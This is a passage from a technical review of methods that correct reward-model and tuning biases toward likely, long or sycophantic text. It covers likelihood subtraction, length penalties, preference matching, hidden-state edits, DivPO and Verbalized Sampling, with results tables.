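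In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, α and β were both 0.5, and the ideal model wrote C, the only good response, 14% of the time. The subtraction restores C to 45%, its share under fair labels. Subtracting (α + β) × log π_ref would also cancel the reference model's prior and raise C to 79%.

α is hard to estimate. Regressing the reward on log-likelihood and subtracting the whole slope would also remove some of the reward for quality, because good responses are often likely. In the earlier example of a reward model trained on fair labels, the reward was 0.43 × s + 0.29 × ℓ, where s is a noisy reading of quality and ℓ is log-likelihood. The slope on ℓ is 0.29 among responses of equal quality, but regressing the reward on ℓ alone gives 0.5, because likelier responses also tend to have a higher s.

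| Subtracted from the reward | Which of two equally good responses scores higher, on average | Correlation of reward with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The likelier one | 0.76 |
| 0.29 × ℓ | Neither | 0.71 |
| 0.5 × ℓ | The less likely one | 0.57 |

Subtracting the full slope of reward on likelihood replaces a bias toward likely responses with a bias against them, and makes the reward much less accurate. Even subtracting the right amount loses some accuracy, because likelihood helped predict quality. This loss shrinks as the reward model gets better at measuring quality directly.

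Collecting more votes can't determine the right α. *BA-DPO* (2026) models labellers who each add a personal bonus for some attribute of a response. If every labeller's bonus falls by the same amount and the attribute's true reward rises by that amount, the predicted votes don't change. Under certain conditions, the votes can show which labellers are more biased than others, but not how biased they are on average. If all labellers favour likely text equally, their votes look the same as if likely text were better.

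Pairs matched for quality provide the missing information, if the matching is good. Zhang and colleagues matched theirs on correctness and got an α of 0.57 per unit of average log-likelihood, but they didn't try subtracting the likelihood term from the reward. Doing so could reward incoherence. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised the sampling temperature, their stories became less coherent and the average log-likelihood fell by 0.77 per token. Subtracting the likelihood term would have raised those stories' rewards by about 0.44.

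Subtracting the total log-likelihood would cause a different problem by rewarding needless length. With α converted to about 0.005 for totals, 200 extra tokens with an average log-probability of −1 would add 1 to the reward.

Rewording a response and measuring how its reward changes would give a cleaner estimate. *RewardExplainer* (2026) does something similar for other biases. It identifies features that a reward model favours, such as friendly framing or step-by-step structure, and rewrites rejected responses to include them. The rewritten responses become new training data in which the feature no longer goes with a better answer. Applying this method to likelihood would require readers to confirm that the two wordings in each pair were equally good.

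### What a length penalty did

Developers have penalised length in the same way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 from the reward for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, though scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change. The model also stated higher confidence in its answers, and that confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Tuning without the penalty hadn't changed confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused these problems. A likely reason is that hedging makes answers longer, and reward models already tend to prefer confident answers.

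Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test responses can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or shifts the bias to another feature, even if the researchers know the true reward. In the proof, they keep the rewards, the correction and the test data the same and vary only the reference model, which changes what the tuned model writes.

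The remedy is to tune one model with the correction and one without, then compare their responses on quality and on other suspect features. None of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported all the evidence needed for this comparison. A test of a likelihood correction would have to measure at least length and coherence, since both are closely tied to likelihood.

### Matching the spread of preferences

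Xiao and colleagues change the training objective instead of the reward. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer tea to coffee. The tuned model should then suggest tea 60% of the time, whatever the reference model did. The general target is

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to one. The odds between any two responses then equal the Bradley–Terry odds that a labeller would prefer one to the other.

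To find an objective with this solution, they add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the reward and solve for it. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't help, so r + R(π) + π × R′(π) must be the same for every response. Under the target, r is log π plus a constant. Substituting this gives

R(π) + π × R′(π) = −log π + constant.

The left side is the derivative of π × R(π). Integrating both sides and dividing by π gives

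R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The terms with C₁ and C₂ contribute the same amount whatever the model does, so only −log π matters. Its average is the model's entropy, so this is the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with its weight fixed at 1. With a weight of 0.5, the model would suggest tea 69% of the time.

The model's probabilities match people's preferences between individual responses, but not between opinions. Suppose 60% of people prefer a response recommending tea to one recommending coffee. If there were three equally good ways to recommend tea and only one to recommend coffee, the model would recommend tea 82% of the time. Any bias in the labels also remains in the reward, as it does with any entropy bonus.

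In practice, the plain version failed badly on OPT-1.3B. The tuned model had a perplexity of 2,343, compared with about 7 under the usual KL penalty, and its sentences didn't read naturally. Llama-2-7B did much better, with a perplexity of 7.15 against 5.48 under the KL penalty. The likely cause is the number of possible strings. OPT's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish. Even if each one gets a tiny probability, together they can outweigh the sensible responses.

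Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference model back in a conditional version, which uses the entropy term where the reference model's probability is above a threshold and the ordinary KL penalty where it is below. The reference model still determines what counts as sensible text, but above the threshold its probabilities no longer affect the result. They write the rule for whole responses, but the thresholds they tested, 0.1 to 0.5, make sense only for single tokens, because almost no full response is that probable.

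Success was measured by how closely the tuned model's relative probabilities for two responses matched the reward model's preference between them, with zero meaning a perfect match. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B with β = 1.

| Method | Distance from the reward model's preferences | Average length in tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 2.23 | 108 | 4.82 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.5 | 1.62 | 227 | 5.08 |
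| Conditional, threshold 0.3 | 1.57 | 254 | 5.64 |
| Conditional, threshold 0.1 | 1.71 | 256 | 10.73 |

The best setting reduced the distance by 29%, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. With β at 0.1, the best reduction for Llama was only 13%. Responses also became more than twice as long. Measured entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at a threshold of 0.3, although the new term is supposed to raise it. The distance measures agreement with the reward model, which is what the method optimises, so these gains don't show that people would find the responses better or more varied.

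### Editing the reward model

Another option is to remove a bias from the reward model's hidden state before the last layer turns it into a score. Fein and colleagues did this for length. They took concise and wordy versions of correct answers to school maths questions, averaged the hidden states of each group, and used the difference between the averages as a "length direction". They then removed the component along that direction from each response's hidden state.

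The table shows how often four of their reward models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer: before → after | Wordy correct answer: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

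DeBERTa, the oldest model, had seemed good at recognising wordy correct answers only because it scored long answers higher. The newer models scored long answers too low, because their developers had overcorrected when choosing training data to discourage a preference for length. Removing the length direction narrowed the gap in every case, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

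Whether a correction appears to work also depends on whether researchers measure the bias across prompts or among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues retested an earlier method that estimates the effect of length across all prompts together. Across the pooled prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among responses to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models now tended to give shorter responses higher rewards, and in three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. A likelihood correction could easily have the same problem, since Zenn and Geiping found that likelihood predicts correctness across questions but barely does so among answers to one question.

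Fein and colleagues expect sensitivity to particular language models' styles to be hard to correct this way, but they didn't test such a correction on the rewards. They trained a simple classifier to detect style from the hidden states. It scored 0.66 to 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and 0.53 to 0.62 after they removed one direction. The lower scores are close to guessing, so the case against a simple fix for style is weaker than the paper suggests.

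Their results for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, show the risk more clearly. On school maths questions, removing an "agreement direction" from AllenAI-Llama-8B lowered its acceptance of users' correct suggestions from 96% to 28% and raised its acceptance of incorrect ones from 76% to 89%. Agreement and likelihood are both often signs of a good answer. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which reweights training pairs to remove biases, makes the similar point that surface cues do predict the chosen response in the training data.

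Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, adjust a reward model's neurons without retraining it. They look for neurons whose activity correlates with any of five cues: length, paragraph breaks, bold text, exclamation marks and words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a response, they hold those neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, at their median values. This is meant to estimate what the reward would be if the responses didn't differ in these cues.

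Accuracy on RewardBench rose slightly, from 88.96% to 89.13% for a 2-billion-parameter reward model and from 86.68% to 86.80% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A plain length penalty did as well as the neuron method or better overall, but unlike that method, it made both models less accurate on pairs where the longer response was better.

Shinoda and colleagues also used the edited reward models to label data for DPO. With labels from the smaller edited model, a Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 47.5% to 50.1%, whereas the length penalty lowered it to 40.2%. A Gemma model's win rate fell from 57.2% to 56.6% with labels from an edited model. Shinoda and colleagues choose which neurons to edit by correlation, so some may also carry information about quality, and a neuron that tracks likelihood would be especially likely to.

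### Training on rare, good responses

Developers can also keep the reward unchanged and choose different training pairs. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivPO, which samples a pool of responses to each prompt and scores them with a reward model. Ordinary DPO would usually contrast the best response with the worst. DivPO instead pairs the rarest high-scoring response with the most common low-scoring one, then trains on that pair with the usual DPO loss.

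DivPO has a setting that determines how much reward it may give up. If scores in a pool run from 0 to 10 and the setting is 20%, any response above 8 can be chosen and any below 2 can be rejected. At 0%, DivPO is the same as ordinary DPO. Rarity can be measured by a response's probability under the model, by how unusual its words are, or by asking a language model to pick the most unusual response.

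When asked to invent people, each with a name, birthplace and job, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named more than a tenth of them Astrid. The version of DivPO that keeps sampling new responses during training increased the variety of these details by up to 30% over the original model and 45.6% over DPO. For stories, Lanchantin and colleagues report a 74.6% increase in diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

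In the test with invented people, every correctly formatted answer earned the same reward, so preferring rare ones didn't lower the reward. Even so, the team added ordinary pairs of valid and invalid answers to keep quality from falling. That risk is greater for open-ended text, where the rarest response with a high score may be one that the reward model scored too highly. Accepting only a narrow range of scores doesn't protect against that error.

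*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) surveys related methods. One gives unusual answers more weight in the training objective, and another, CRPO, rewards novelty and surprise alongside usefulness. Spectrum Tuning trains on many valid answers to the same request. Like DivPO, these methods encourage variety directly, without needing to estimate how much the labels favoured likely text.

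### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy, Verbalized Sampling, that needs no training. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke, and picks one from the list. A tuned model's most typical answer to this request is a varied list rather than a single stock joke.

The table shows the average diversity of several models' responses, measured by differences in meaning, where 100% is the maximum.

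| Task | One answer per request | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, and adding probabilities contributes less. But when people rated diversity on a four-point scale, only jokes followed this pattern, with ratings rising from 1.83 to 2.93 with a list and 3.01 with probabilities. For poems and stories, adding probabilities helped more than the list did. Story ratings rose from 2.74 to 2.76 with a list and 3.06 with probabilities.

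Verbalized Sampling also shows that tuning hadn't erased the missing variety. After DPO, a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model kept 23.8% of its base model's diversity with ordinary requests for poems and 66.8% with Verbalized Sampling.

This takes more computation, since the model generates five responses when the user may want only one. A Claude model also judged quality to be lower with the standard prompt, and the drop was larger for smaller models such as GPT-4.1 mini. Versions that had the model reason first or spread the request over several turns avoided most of this loss and improved quality in the larger models.

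The method recovers something closer to the original frequencies than to quality. In the US states test, asking for probabilities brought Claude 4 Sonnet's answers close to the states' frequencies in pretraining text. That undoes much of the sharpening, but a cliché that was common before tuning will still be common. Users can also ask only for responses with a probability below a threshold such as 10%, which increased diversity further in the tests. The model writes these probabilities as part of its answer, so they may not match the probabilities it actually assigns.

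### Which correction fits which source

| Source of frequency | Correction | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Subtract α × log-likelihood, with α estimated from equally good responses | Weak: the HelpSteer estimate of α doesn't control for coherence, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the subtraction |
| Labels from an AI judge | Use some human labels to measure and subtract the judge's extra bias | Good for random errors in labels; removes only the bias that people don't share |
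| Reward model | Remove a direction from the hidden state, or train on more preference pairs | Good for length, but poor for sycophancy; about 100,000 pairs largely closed the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but not the gap with Qwen-based ones |
| Objective | Conditional preference matching | Moderate: 29% and 41% closer to the reward model's preferences, with much longer responses from Llama |
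| Sampling | Reward unlikely correct answers, or train on rare responses with high scores | Good where a program can check answers; riskier with a learned reward |
| Loops | Keep the original data and a fixed reference model | Good in small experiments; rare details may still disappear |
| Any of these, after tuning | Verbalized Sampling | Good for variety; restores earlier frequencies and can lower quality in smaller models |
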